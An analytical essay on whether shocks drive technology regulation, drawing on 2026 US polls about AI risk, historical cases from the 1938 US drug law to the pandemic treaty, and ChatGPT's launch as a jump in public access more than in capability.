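In September 2026, amid warnings from the heads of AI companies, the London polling firm Public First surveyed 2,064 US adults online for Politico. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 63% saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI would eventually destroy humanity. The 63% consists of 17% who called that outcome "almost certain", 20% who called the risk significant and 26% who called it moderate.

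Other polls produced very different numbers because their questions were different. In a poll of 3,008 registered voters in late May and early June, 27% thought human extinction from AI was likely (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, in the magazine *The Argument*). In late September, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. A person can be somewhat concerned about extinction, see a moderate risk of it and still think it unlikely, so these three figures do not show that fear nearly tripled over the summer.

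Comparing answers to the same question from the same pollster is safer. Quinnipiac found that 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March, even though the breach and the September warnings had come in between. YouGov found signs of growing concern. It headlined its poll of 18–21 September *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* shows that the share of liberals concerned that AI could end humanity had grown from 42% in 2023 to 61%, while the share of conservatives had barely changed, from 45% to 44%.

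Some of the alarm clearly predated the breach. Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026) reported in May that 71% of Americans thought AI development was moving too fast. Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reported that an AP-NORC poll in October put the figure at 64%. Different pollsters ran the two surveys, so the lower number is not good evidence of a decline.

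People can also be concerned about AI without making it a priority. AI's *salience*, or how prominent it is in the minds of the public and decision-makers at a given time, was low even among people who feared the worst. In *The Argument*'s poll, 6% of voters named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction was likely and still left AI out of their top two, which is more than nine in ten of those who expected extinction. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *Trump's AI stance is politically toxic*, cited the pollster David Shor in reporting that AI ranked 22nd among voters' issues in mid-September, at about the same time as Politico's 63% result.

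Jain suggested that AI's danger stays theoretical for voters until they see it in their own lives, and that their opinions can then change fast. He compared this to the end of *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that protected abortion rights across the United States. Polls had shown beforehand that ending it would be unpopular, but not how much it would hurt Republicans. If he is right about AI, a shock could make it a higher priority for voters even if it barely changed how many were worried, and polls that measure only concern would mostly miss that effect.

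Legislatures can still pass laws on an issue that ranks low. Shor described AI as roughly tied with crime, on which legislatures regularly pass laws. But strong public support does not guarantee legislation. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86% of Americans wanted AI companies to have to meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development. A week later, Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026) reported a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which most voters wanted new AI regulations and thought that neither the administration nor Congress took the risks seriously enough.

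None of these polls can show whether public opinion moved institutions. If concern rose in 2023 and governments acted soon afterwards, voters may have pushed them, or voters and officials may have reacted separately to the same events. Officials may also have influenced voters by talking about AI. A panel that interviews the same people repeatedly can show who changed their mind. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI W38 Topline* (2026) reports a survey of 1,320 US adults that ended on 19 July, two days before OpenAI disclosed the breach. The centre had also interviewed 1,241 of them in February and March, so another round could show how their views changed after the disclosure. Finding out why a legislator supported a bill would require evidence from inside the legislature, such as drafts, testimony and interviews with staff.

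## How earlier technologies came to be regulated

For older technologies, historians can often find out from hearings, drafts and archives why legislators backed a law. Many of these laws followed a crisis, tragedy or scandal, but in most of the famous cases people had begun work on the measure before the disaster, and some measures came without one. *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (2007), a study of the 1938 US drug law, describes it as a commonplace among scholars that new regulatory laws follow such events.

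### Measures that followed a shock

The last column of this table gives the time from the shock to the signing, adoption or founding.

| Shock | Earlier work | Measure | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths from elixir sulfanilamide, October 1937 | Reform bill from 1933 | US Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, June 1938 | 8 months |
| US outcry over thalidomide, July 1962 | Senate hearings from 1959 | Kefauver-Harris Amendments, October 1962 | 3 months |
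| Three Mile Island nuclear accident, March 1979 | None specific to the measure | Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, December 1979 | 9 months |
| Chernobyl nuclear accident, April 1986 | International guidelines from 1983 and 1984 | Two international conventions, September 1986 | 5 months |
| Edward Snowden's leaks on surveillance, June 2013 | Draft regulation from January 2012 | EU General Data Protection Regulation, April 2016 | 34 months |

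Elixir sulfanilamide was a liquid form of a useful drug for streptococcal infections. Its manufacturer dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poison, and sold it without testing it for toxicity. More than 100 people died, many of them children. *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981) reports that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could seize the medicine only because the word "elixir" implied that it contained alcohol, which it did not. If the company had called it a "solution", the FDA would have had no legal power to recover it.

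The deaths exposed a gap that reformers were already trying to close. Their bill had been deadlocked since 1933, according to USP, which sets quality standards for American medicines. Ballentine writes that by 1937 the two sides had resolved most of their arguments but Congress had stalled. The disaster got the bill moving and led Congress to add a requirement that companies show a new drug is safe before selling it.

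Thalidomide, a sedative that doctors also gave for morning sickness, caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 babies worldwide. A German paediatrician, Widukind Lenz, announced his suspicions about the drug in November 1961, and many countries had banned it by the following March. The American outcry came only in July 1962. Senator Estes Kefauver helped to produce it by alerting the press that month, in order to revive a drug bill that he thought was losing momentum, according to *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)*. The bill became law in October, three months after the outcry and eleven months after Lenz's announcement.

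Kefauver had begun his hearings because he thought drugs cost too much and advertisements misled patients, according to FDA's *Kefauver-Harris Amendments Revolutionized Drug Development*. The resulting law is best known for making companies prove that a drug works. Thalidomide did work as a sedative, but it was unsafe, and an FDA medical officer, Frances Kelsey, had already kept it off the American market under the 1938 law. Charles Hooper and David Henderson, quoted in Econlib's *Two Thalidomide Disasters*, argue that the new rules would have done little or nothing to prevent the tragedy and have caused deaths by slowing drug development. Approvals did fall from an average of 46.2 new drugs a year to 15.7 in the next decade, but these averages do not show how many of the missing drugs would have been useful.

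The critics' case is weaker for other parts of the law. While its application was pending, the company had sent American doctors more than 2.5 million thalidomide tablets for trials, and the doctors gave them to about 20,000 patients. The amendments required companies to submit plans for such trials and investigators to record who received the drugs. A shock can therefore help pass measures that address what went wrong, along with others that their sponsors had wanted for different reasons.

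The response to Three Mile Island was different because no draft had been prepared beforehand. The reactor in Pennsylvania partly melted down but released very little radiation, and nobody died. NRC's *Progress, Status & Plans of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1980) is the transcript of a meeting at which the institute's chairman, William Lee, explained its origins to the federal nuclear regulator. He said that power companies had the idea for the institute within two months of the accident, after realising that they had "equated safety with compliance with regulation". The institute would inspect every plant and compare it with standards stricter than the law. It had a budget of $11 million for 1980, and by March it had 36 staff, 11 of them on loan from the companies.

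An industry can set up such a body without a vote in Congress, which probably helps explain the speed. The industry was also responding to a presidential commission that was investigating the accident. The commission's October report recommended that the industry develop its own standards of excellence, according to NEI's *Lessons From the 1979 Accident at Three Mile Island*. The Option Space adds that INPO became the model for a worldwide association of nuclear operators after Chernobyl.

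The Chernobyl explosion in Soviet Ukraine spread radioactive material across Europe. The Soviet government said nothing until workers at a Swedish plant had detected the radiation and Sweden had pressed Moscow for an explanation. Five months after the explosion, member states of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) adopted one convention on warning other countries of an accident and another on helping after one. The agency had already written guidelines on both subjects, according to a note to its *Conventions on Nuclear Accidents* (1986). The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident (Early Notification Convention)* gives 27 October 1986 as the date the warning convention took effect. Neither treaty covered the safety of the reactors themselves, and countries did not agree on a convention about that until 1994.

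Snowden, a former contractor for US intelligence, leaked documents about mass surveillance while the European Parliament was considering new rules on personal data. Rossi (2018), in *How the Snowden Revelations Saved the EU General Data Protection Regulation*, argues that before the leaks, technology companies had been persuading the Parliament to weaken the proposal. A speech by the EU's justice commissioner supports this account, because it was still urging people to resist attempts to weaken data protection the day before the first reports on the PRISM surveillance programme. Rossi measured the salience of internet privacy by counting articles in leading newspapers in the EU's five largest countries, and found that it tripled after the leaks. The Parliament then supported stronger rules.

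Laurer and Seidl (2020), in *Regulating the European data-driven economy*, agree that the leaks kept the regulation from being weakened, but they credit data protection institutions with securing a strong first draft. The leaks were about government spying, whereas the regulation mainly constrains companies and does not cover national security. A shock can thus strengthen a law on a related subject if that law is already moving through a legislature. The process was still slow, and the regulation applied only from May 2018, nearly five years after the leaks.

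### Measures that came slowly or in advance

American steamboats show how hard it can be to tell whether a measure followed a shock. Boilers exploded repeatedly from 1816 and killed thousands of people. Alabama required inspections in 1826 and other states followed, but Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion* notes that these laws covered only journeys within each state. *Gently Down the Stream* (2002), a Harvard student paper, says that steamboat owners opposed federal regulation, experts disagreed about what caused the explosions, and members of Congress doubted that the Constitution let them interfere.

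Congress passed a loosely worded steamboat law in 1838. *Steamboat Regulatory Documents* (Stein, 1992) describes its second attempt, in 1852, which had tougher rules and nine supervising inspectors. The second attempt suggests slow learning from experience, but it also came after seven explosions had killed more than 700 people in eight months, according to the encyclopedia article *Steamboat Act of 1852*. Whether the 1852 law counts as a response to gradual exposure or to a shock depends on whether a historian starts the story in 1816 or in late 1851.

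*Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* used new data on explosions, deaths and traffic, and found that the 1852 law sharply reduced explosions at first but the 1838 law did not. Travel was getting steadily safer per person and mile all along, and federal research on boilers may have improved safety more than the regulations did. Counting only laws would miss much of this adaptation.

Tobacco comes closer to a case in which evidence and harm built up gradually, without a sudden shock. The first major studies linking smoking to lung cancer appeared in Britain and the United States in 1950. The US Surgeon General endorsed the link in a report in January 1964, Congress required warning labels in 1965, and it banned cigarette advertising on radio and television in 1970. The FDA gained authority over tobacco products only in 2009. Smoking killed far more people than all the accidents in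 the table, but they died one at a time and decades after they began to smoke. Even so, the 1964 report gave journalists and legislators a specific occasion to discuss evidence that had accumulated over years. The Surgeon General released it on a Saturday, partly to get it into the Sunday newspapers, and it became one of the year's biggest stories.

An early shock over leaded petrol changed little. In October 1924 five workers making the lead additive died at a refinery in New Jersey, and several cities and states banned the fuel. The manufacturer suspended sales in 1925, but sales resumed in 1926 after a committee of experts found no good grounds for prohibition. The US government did not order refiners to start cutting lead until 1973. By then scientists had much better evidence of widespread contamination, and carmakers needed unleaded petrol because lead ruined the catalytic converters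 they were about to fit. The United States banned leaded petrol for road vehicles from 1996, and the last country to sell it stopped in 2021.

Industry sometimes asks for regulation. The US Air Commerce Act of May 1926 had the government license pilots, certify aircraft and set traffic rules. Aviation businesses wanted it because they believed few people would fly, and few investors would fund airlines, until someone enforced safety standards. A shock also played some part. After the navy airship *Shenandoah* crashed in September 1925, a public row led President Coolidge to appoint a board on aviation policy, which recommended federal regulation. But the companies' interest in the law came from ordinary commercial experience rather than from the crash.

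Genetics provides the clearest case of acting in advance. In 1974 a group of leading biologists published a letter asking colleagues to pause certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. About 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 to agree on precautions, and the US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines in June 1976. No accident had happened, so the only shock was the letter. The letter worked, but under favourable conditions. The field was small, its leaders were worried about their own work, and one public funder could require its grantees to follow the guidelines without waiting for Congress.

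### The ozone layer

The 1987 treaty to protect the ozone layer followed both slow preparation and a shock. In 1974 two chemists, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, were destroying the layer, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978, but chemical companies fought wider controls for a decade. In May 1985 British scientists reported a large hole in the layer over Antarctica. In September 1987, 28 months after that report and 13 years after the hypothesis, countries agreed in Montreal to cut CFC production.

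The Option Space attributes this success largely to conditions already in place by 1985. The UN Environment Programme had built a forum for negotiation. The chemical company DuPont had found profitable substitutes, which led it to support regulation it had previously opposed. The Reagan administration generally disliked regulation, but Secretary of State George Shultz found the science convincing. The treaty began with modest cuts that countries could deepen later, and they have since phased out 98% of the substances it covers.

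Lists of precedents can exaggerate the effect of the ozone hole's discovery. AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023) lists both the Montreal treaty and the earlier Vienna Convention as results of it. But countries adopted the Vienna Convention in March 1985, two months before the British scientists published their discovery. The convention required no cuts in CFCs because governments had not been able to agree on any. The discovery may have helped end that disagreement, though DuPont's substitutes are a rival explanation. The discovery fairly clearly did not start the process, but it is much harder to tell how long the process would have taken without it.

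### Shocks that produced little

The accident at Japan's Fukushima nuclear plant in March 2011 received the same rating as Chernobyl, the highest on the international scale. This time the IAEA's members adopted only a non-binding action plan. Switzerland later proposed a binding amendment to the 1994 safety convention, but in 2015 the parties settled for a declaration without legal force. Fukushima had a larger effect on some countries' own policies. Japan shut down all its reactors and later reopened some, and Germany decided to close its own for good. Whether Fukushima counts as a major cause of policy change therefore depends on whether a researcher looks at national decisions or at treaties.

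COVID-19 killed far more people than SARS in 2003 or the 2014 Ebola epidemic in West Africa. Chatham House cites more than seven million officially recorded deaths and estimates of total excess deaths between 19.2 million and 36.3 million. The earlier outbreaks had already exposed weaknesses in international preparation. After SARS, governments strengthened the existing International Health Regulations. After Ebola, they heard many calls for better coordination but agreed no new treaty.

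COVID-19 did eventually lead to a treaty. Members of the World Health Organization (WHO) decided in December 2021 to negotiate a pandemic agreement and adopted it in May 2025, more than five years after WHO had declared an emergency. The Option Space calls it the first legally binding global treaty on pandemic preparedness. But it did not take effect on adoption. Governments postponed opening it for signature until they had settled how countries would share samples of dangerous pathogens and the vaccines that companies develop from them. The treaty also gives WHO no power to enforce its terms, and the United States did not take part. Chatham House says that provisions on fair access to vaccines and on funding are either missing or non-binding.

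The size of a disaster is evidently a poor guide to the size of the response. The Three Mile Island accident killed nobody, but within a year it had changed how the nuclear industry inspected itself. Bracy (2026), in *AI risks are here*, reports that Simon MacDougall, a privacy executive, made a similar point at an AI governance conference: "it's not always the biggest event that drives new regulation". He thought that timing, public pressure, media reaction and the way shocks combine also mattered.

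### Five conditions for an international agreement

The Option Space proposes that shocks are more likely to lead to international agreements when five conditions already hold. It bases these conditions partly on Chernobyl and COVID-19, so neither is an independent test of them. Fukushima is a better test because the review mentions it only briefly. The table applies the conditions to Fukushima and COVID-19, and some of the answers are matters of judgement.

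| Condition | Fukushima | COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|
| **Existing institutions** with expertise and the standing to bring countries together | Yes: the IAEA | Partly: WHO had experts but little authority |
| **Clear attribution** of the harm to a cause | Yes: a tsunami disabled the plant's cooling | No: governments disputed the origin of the virus |
| **Cross-border harm** | Little: the serious damage was in Japan | Yes: almost every country suffered |
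| **Political alignment** of governments' interests | No: many did not want binding new rules | No: countries competed for vaccines, and China and the US blamed each other |
| **Available solutions** | Partly: experts knew of safety improvements, but many were costly for old plants | Partly: vaccines arrived quickly, but not an agreed way to share them |
| *Result* | Non-binding plan within months | Treaty with large gaps after five years |

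Fukushima fits the proposal well. It resembled Chernobyl in its official severity, its clear cause and the institution in charge, but it did much less harm abroad and led to no treaty. But governments may have done less after Fukushima partly because they had already taken the easy steps after Chernobyl. When Chernobyl happened, countries had no binding duty to warn their neighbours of an accident, a gap that was easy to fix. By 2011 they had that duty, and the remaining proposals would have required expensive changes to their own reactors.

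COVID-19 is harder to interpret because it clearly met only one of the conditions and still led to a treaty. This is a counterexample if the treaty counts as a success, but the treaty's delay and gaps could also be read as support for the proposal. The proposal does not specify how many conditions an event must meet or which matter most, and The Option Space presents it as a rough map rather than a predictive model.

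The ozone treaty, which the review counts as its greatest success, raises a difficulty with attribution because governments signed it before scientists had shown that CFCs caused the hole. Scientists announced the first decisive results, from research flights over Antarctica, two weeks after the signing. Governments acted on a general theory of ozone loss, without proof of what had caused the hole that alarmed the public. Political alignment has a different weakness in that it comes close to restating the result, since governments reach agreements when they are willing to. It is useful as a condition only if an observer can detect it beforehand, as with DuPont's commercial interest in replacing CFCs.

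Chatham House's comparison of three other crises led to a similar list. It differs importantly in suggesting that the harm should fall equally on all the major powers, so that none can shift the blame or gain an advantage. The 2008 financial crisis came close to this, unlike Chernobyl, whose fallout reached much of Europe but did little harm in the United States. Both lists include existing institutions and a clear account of the problem. The evidence for institutions is stronger, and includes how quickly the IAEA's staff could turn their own guidelines into treaties.

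### Why famous cases mislead

Studying only disasters that led to laws can show how a disaster leads to a law, but not how often this happens. It also leaves out laws that were passed without a disaster. Matejova's *Silver Linings*, for example, studied three of "the most impactful oil spills in recent history". This is a sensible way to trace how spills change institutions, but it leaves out the spills that changed nothing.

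Studying only the famous cases can be badly misleading, as an invented example shows. Suppose a historian could examine 1,000 years of regulation across many industries and countries. A disaster occurred in 100 of those years, and a major law followed in 10 of them. Legislatures also passed 45 major laws in the 900 years without a disaster. Disasters doubled the chance of a major law, from 5% to 10%, but 90% of disasters were not followed by one, and 82% of the laws were passed without a disaster. Someone who studied only the ten famous cases would see a law after every disaster and might conclude that laws depend on disasters.

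The history of the 1938 drug law includes some of the missing cases, in which harm did not lead to a new law. After the elixir deaths, the head of the FDA reminded the public that another drug, dinitrophenol, had killed and blinded people for years, that a treatment for rheumatism had caused fatal liver damage, and that radium preparations had poisoned patients. Some of this harm occurred while the reform bill was before Congress, but it did not get the bill passed. The elixir killed many children within weeks, and investigators could trace every death to one product. This may explain why the elixir had an effect that the earlier harms did not, but a historian who knew only about the elixir would have had no other cases to compare it with.

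When disasters are frequent, it is hard to tell from a law's timing whether a disaster prompted it. In the months before the 1852 steamboat law, a boiler exploded about every five weeks, so a law passed at any point in that period would have come shortly after an explosion, even if explosions had no influence on when Congress acted.

Two studies reduce these problems by starting with the shocks and then tracing what followed. Kahn (2007), in *Environmental disasters as risk regulation catalysts*, examined votes in the US House of Representatives after Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill and two chemical disasters. On average, representatives were less likely to vote for environmental bills connected with these events than for other environmental bills, though liberals from the Northeast were more likely to. In a news release about the study, *Environmental Disasters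 Reduce the Likelihood of Pro-Green Votes by Members of Congress* (2007), Kahn explained that a disaster strengthens environmentalists' position, and that they then propose bills that go too far for moderates.

After the Three Mile Island accident, the House rejected a six-month halt to new construction permits for nuclear plants by 254 votes to 135, but approved an extra $5 million to train inspectors by 350 to 10. Kahn's main data left out the second vote because they came from a list of key votes compiled by environmental campaigners. His result therefore applies to contested bills and does not show that disasters reduce total regulation. A disaster could bring so many more bills to a vote that more of them pass, even if each is less likely to pass.

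Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues (2021) compared 85 countries in *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change for improved disaster risk reduction*. They used governments' ratings of their own progress, from 1 to 5, on 22 activities such as early warning and preparedness. They tested whether countries that had suffered unusually frequent or severe floods, storms and other natural hazards between 2007 and 2011 improved more by 2015. The researchers found no greater improvement in these countries, whether they measured severity by deaths, people affected or economic losses. Chile and Japan had both suffered far more than usual, but Chile's average score rose by 0.85 while Japan's hardly changed.

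74% of the countries reported progress, with or without unusual disasters. All of them had signed up to the same international programme in 2005, which may have kept them improving in ordinary years. The study is strong evidence against the idea that disasters reliably lead to better policy, but it is a limited guide to new technologies. Floods and storms are familiar, and most governments already had agencies to deal with them. Officials also graded their own work, and a country that passed one important law after a flood might have seen little change in its average across 22 scores.

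## ChatGPT's launch: a jump in access more than in capability

Most of the shocks behind famous laws on earlier technologies were accidents or scandals, but ChatGPT's launch on 30 November 2022 was the release of a free product. OpenAI had already been selling the underlying technology to software developers, and its own staff expected little from the product.

### The models before ChatGPT

ChatGPT descends from GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI opened to outsiders in June 2020 through an application programming interface (API), which lets developers connect a model to their own software. People had to request access, and OpenAI reviewed every product built on GPT-3 before it could go live. The company was especially wary of products that let people generate large amounts of text from any prompt, because it thought these were easy to misuse.

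In November 2021, OpenAI dropped the waiting list for developers in supported countries. Tens of thousands of developers were already using its models, according to the company (OpenAI, 2021).

The next change made the models easier to direct. GPT-3 had learned to predict the next word in text from the internet, so it did not reliably do what users asked. OpenAI trained it further on answers that people had written and on people's rankings of its own answers. The resulting InstructGPT models became the default on OpenAI's API in January 2022. *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (OpenAI, 2022) describes this training as a way to "unlock" abilities that GPT-3 already had but users found hard to draw out.

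OpenAI gave developers the first models in its GPT-3.5 series. It made ChatGPT by tuning a GPT-3.5 model for conversation. That model had finished training in early 2022. OpenAI (2022) introduced ChatGPT as a free research preview and called it "the latest step" in its iterative deployment of AI.

| Date | Release | Who could use it | What was new |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | GPT-3 on the API | Approved applicants | A general-purpose text generator |
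| November 2021 | API without a waiting list | Developers in supported countries | Easier access |
| January 2022 | InstructGPT as the API's default | Developers | Better at following instructions |
| During 2022 | First GPT-3.5 models | Developers | Better at understanding language |
| 30 November 2022 | ChatGPT | The public in supported countries, free | Conversation on an ordinary web page |

The last step, offering an open-ended product to the general public, was a large one by the standards OpenAI had set in 2020, when it reviewed every such product before allowing it.

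### How small the technical step was

In *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built*, published in *MIT Technology Review*, Heaven (2023) interviewed four of the people who made ChatGPT. OpenAI co-founder John Schulman said standard tests showed little difference in raw ability between ChatGPT and earlier models, but that ChatGPT was "more accessible and usable". Jan Leike, who led the company's work on making AI do what its users want, said the same basic models had been available through OpenAI's API for almost a year.

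These recollections came three months later, from speakers who had some reason to call the step modest. OpenAI had done little more to prepare for this release than for earlier ones, and Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy there, justified this by saying that GPT-3.5 was already in use and "safe enough".

A betting pool held before the launch is better evidence of what OpenAI employees expected. According to an account in *The Atlantic* quoted by Willison (2023), they guessed how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week, and the highest guess was 100,000. OpenAI's president announced that it had reached a million users within five days. The launch was so quiet that many employees who were not directly involved did not notice it.

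Outside tests broadly support the makers. *How Robust is GPT-3.5 to Predecessors?* (2023) found that two GPT-3.5 models, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, were much better than a tuned version of GPT-3 at most language tasks, including reading comprehension. Developers had access to text-davinci-002 months before ChatGPT appeared. *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models* (2023) found that text-davinci-003 was no better than text-davinci-002 on most tasks, and that gpt-3.5-turbo, the version of ChatGPT's model that OpenAI later offered to developers, was about as good as text-davinci-003. Most of the measured improvement therefore came before the launch.

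OpenAI released text-davinci-003 to developers in the same week as ChatGPT, and VentureBeat covered the two together. The models had similar test scores, but only ChatGPT, which was available on a free chat page, became a worldwide event. This comparison is close to a natural experiment, but it is imperfect because the tests measured language understanding and left out conversation.

A broader measure is less direct. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models on a single scale using their scores on 38 benchmarks, or standard tests. They estimated a capability *C* for each model and a difficulty *D* for each benchmark, using the formula

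score = σ(α × (*C* − *D*))

Here σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0% to 100%, and α sets how steeply scores rise on a given benchmark. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. In a version of the analysis that includes older models, the estimated capability is 1.01 for the tuned GPT-3 and 1.62 for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. Ho and colleagues give no estimate for ChatGPT's original model, and they warn that their estimates for models from before 2023 are especially unreliable.

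Epoch AI, the research organisation where most of them work, publishes an updated index in different units. The closest model on it to the original ChatGPT is GPT-3.5 Turbo from June 2023, which scores 113 (90% confidence interval 105 to 118). GPT-4, released in March 2023, scores 126 (121 to 130). Epoch AI estimates that the best models of this kind improved by 6 points a year, so the 13-point gap equals about two years of progress. This suggests that the larger technical step came with GPT-4 rather than with ChatGPT in November 2022. GPT-4 may also have had its own effect on the public, since the open letter calling for a pause appeared later in the month of its release.

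### How many people used it

The most famous statistic about the launch, that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, comes from a note by analysts at the Swiss bank UBS. Reuters' *ChatGPT sets record for fastest-growing user base* (2023) reported the figure as an estimate of monthly active users in January. News outlets soon repeated it as fact. Fortune (2023), for example, wrote that more than 100 million monthly users "have experimented with ChatGPT".

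UBS relied partly on data from Similarweb, a company that estimates website traffic, which put ChatGPT's average at about 13 million unique visitors a day in January. Converting daily visitors into monthly users requires an assumption about how often people come back. Over 31 days, the daily counts add up to about 400 million, with each person counted once for every day they visited. That makes 100 million people if the average user visited on four days, 50 million if they visited on eight, and 200 million if they visited on two.

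UBS may have had other information to narrow this range, since Similarweb's *ChatGPT Tops 25 Million Daily Visits* describes the estimate as based only "in part" on its data. But in this calculation, the total depends heavily on a number that Similarweb's daily average doesn't include. The same doubt applies to UBS's estimate of 57 million monthly users for the first month, reported in Engadget's *ChatGPT reportedly reached 100 million users in January*.

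There is little doubt that use grew sharply. Synthedia's *OpenAI Rides ChatGPT Momentum to 667M Website Visits* reports that page views on OpenAI's site rose from 183 million in November 2022 to 4.45 billion in January 2023, a 24-fold increase. Even half of the UBS estimate of users would be far more than the tens of thousands of developers who were using OpenAI's models a year earlier.

### The public conversation

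Rauchfleisch and colleagues treat the launch as a focusing event in their study of 3.8 million tweets. They used a later OpenAI model, GPT-4o mini, to classify each tweet as positive, neutral or negative about ChatGPT, and to infer users' countries and occupations from their profiles. Its tone labels matched human checks 87% of the time. The researchers then tested whether the skills users needed for their jobs and the culture of their countries predicted what they wrote and when they joined the discussion.

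About half of the tweets were neutral and 31% were positive, so fewer than one in five were negative. This fits Pew's December 2022 survey, in which concern about AI had barely risen.

Occupation made a detectable but small difference. Each extra point on the scale of programming skill raised the rate at which people joined the conversation by about 10%. People from more individualistic countries joined earlier and were more negative. Some of the hostility came in response to particular posts. On 10 December a user described publishing a children's book made with ChatGPT and other AI tools, and many writers, editors and other creative workers objected.

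Rauchfleisch and colleagues suggest three reasons why ChatGPT got much more public discussion than DALL·E, OpenAI's earlier image generator. More jobs involve writing than making pictures. People also find it harder to tell AI text from human text than to recognise AI images. Microsoft's backing also gave ChatGPT legitimacy and more publicity. These reasons are plausible, but the study did not test them, because it collected only tweets that mentioned ChatGPT.

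They also call the launch "carefully staged" to attract attention, which is hard to reconcile with the betting pool and with the employees who missed the launch. This matters for iterative deployment because, if OpenAI had engineered the spectacle, developers could avoid such shocks by releasing models quietly. But OpenAI seems to have released ChatGPT quietly and still caused a shock.

### Why the reaction was so large

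Free access is the most obvious explanation, and it was probably necessary for a reaction on this scale, since few people would have paid to try an unfamiliar research tool. Neuillé (2025), in *“The Chicken Or The Egg” Of AI Regulation*, argues that it took generative AI from a niche of technical enthusiasts to the mainstream. But easy access cannot have been enough. By the time ChatGPT launched, developers had been able to use GPT-3 without a waiting list for a year, and OpenAI's image generator had been open to the public for two months (OpenAI, *DALL·E now available without waitlist*).

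The chat format may explain more. People could ask for something in ordinary language, see what was wrong with the answer and ask again. Schulman told Heaven that ChatGPT also inferred more readily what users wanted. Anyone could therefore test AI on their own work instead of relying on experts to tell them what it could do. They could also post the results, and Schulman remembered his Twitter feed filling with screenshots in the days after the launch.

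Microsoft's backing came too late to explain the first wave, since ChatGPT had a million users within five days. Tweets about it fell in mid-December and rose again in January, after news of Microsoft's interest and of a paid version, so the company's support probably helped to prolong the attention. The effect of press coverage is harder to isolate because journalists were partly reporting on a reaction that had already begun. Their reports then drew in more users, and the estimate of 100 million users itself became news.

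Free access, the chat format and the chance to try the model first-hand all arrived on the same day, so nobody can measure how much each contributed. Leike told Heaven that OpenAI did not understand why ChatGPT had spread so fast. A model can also cause a shock without public access. Anthropic's Mythos caused alarm in 2026 even though the public could not use it.

A good objection to calling the launch a small step in capability is that usability is itself a capability. If a model can write a decent essay only for people who know how to prompt it, most people cannot get an essay from it. OpenAI's research supports this. Its raters preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to answers from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. By that test, training a model to follow instructions improved its answers more than making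 it a hundred times larger.

ChatGPT also behaved differently from InstructGPT in ways that users would notice. In its launch post, OpenAI showed how both models responded to a request to describe Christopher Columbus's arrival in the United States in 2015. InstructGPT described the visit as real, writing that he was "very excited to be here". ChatGPT responded that Columbus had died in 1506, then described what might have surprised him if he had come in 2015.

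The objection is partly right, but developers had been using models that followed instructions since at least January 2022, so much of the gain in usability also came before the launch. The launch added a web page and tuning for conversation, which Liam Fedus, one of ChatGPT's makers, said had a large positive effect. If these count as capability, the step was moderate instead of small. Even so, the number of people who could use such a model grew far more that day than the model's abilities did.

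### DeepSeek's R1

A second free release caused a different kind of shock. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model, which works through a problem in writing before it answers. R1 did not advance the frontier, scoring 139.7 on Epoch AI's index, slightly below the 142.7 of OpenAI's o1, released five weeks earlier. But anyone could use R1 for free, while OpenAI had reserved its first reasoning models for paying customers.

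The news also upset investors. In *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence*, Baciak, Cellucci and Falkowski (2026) write that this "DeepSeek Moment" wiped out $589 billion in market value and challenged the common assumptions that Western companies had a secure lead and that powerful models had to be very expensive. They also credit it with starting a new rhythm of competing releases.

While ChatGPT had surprised people mainly with what AI could do, DeepSeek's R1 surprised them with who could build it and how cheaply. A politician who reacted to R1 therefore had more reason to worry about falling behind China than to demand safety tests. Such a shock might even weaken support for regulation, so developers and campaigners who expect the next shock to make governments more cautious may be wrong, depending on what surprises people.

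When OpenAI released its first reasoning models, o1-mini and o1-preview, in September 2024, the top score on Epoch AI's index rose from 130.0 to 136.6 in a day. Since then the best models have improved by about 14 points a year, more than twice the rate for models that do not reason. Their release was a larger technical step than DeepSeek's R1, yet it caused much less public excitement. Faster progress in what the best models can do and public shocks can each occur without the other.

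### Gradual for developers, sudden for everyone else

OpenAI had released its language models in fairly small steps since 2020, as iterative deployment recommends. But most of the people who saw those steps before November 2022 were developers. A head teacher or legislator who first encountered the technology through ChatGPT saw more than two years of progress at once. Agarwal told Heaven that OpenAI's staff work on the models so much that they "forget how surprising they can be for the outside world".

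A small technical advance can therefore cause a large public reaction. One launch is not enough to establish how often this happens, and OpenAI had updated ChatGPT several times by March 2023 without a comparable reaction. If the company had kept its models secret for longer, its first public release might have involved a more powerful model and caused a greater shock.

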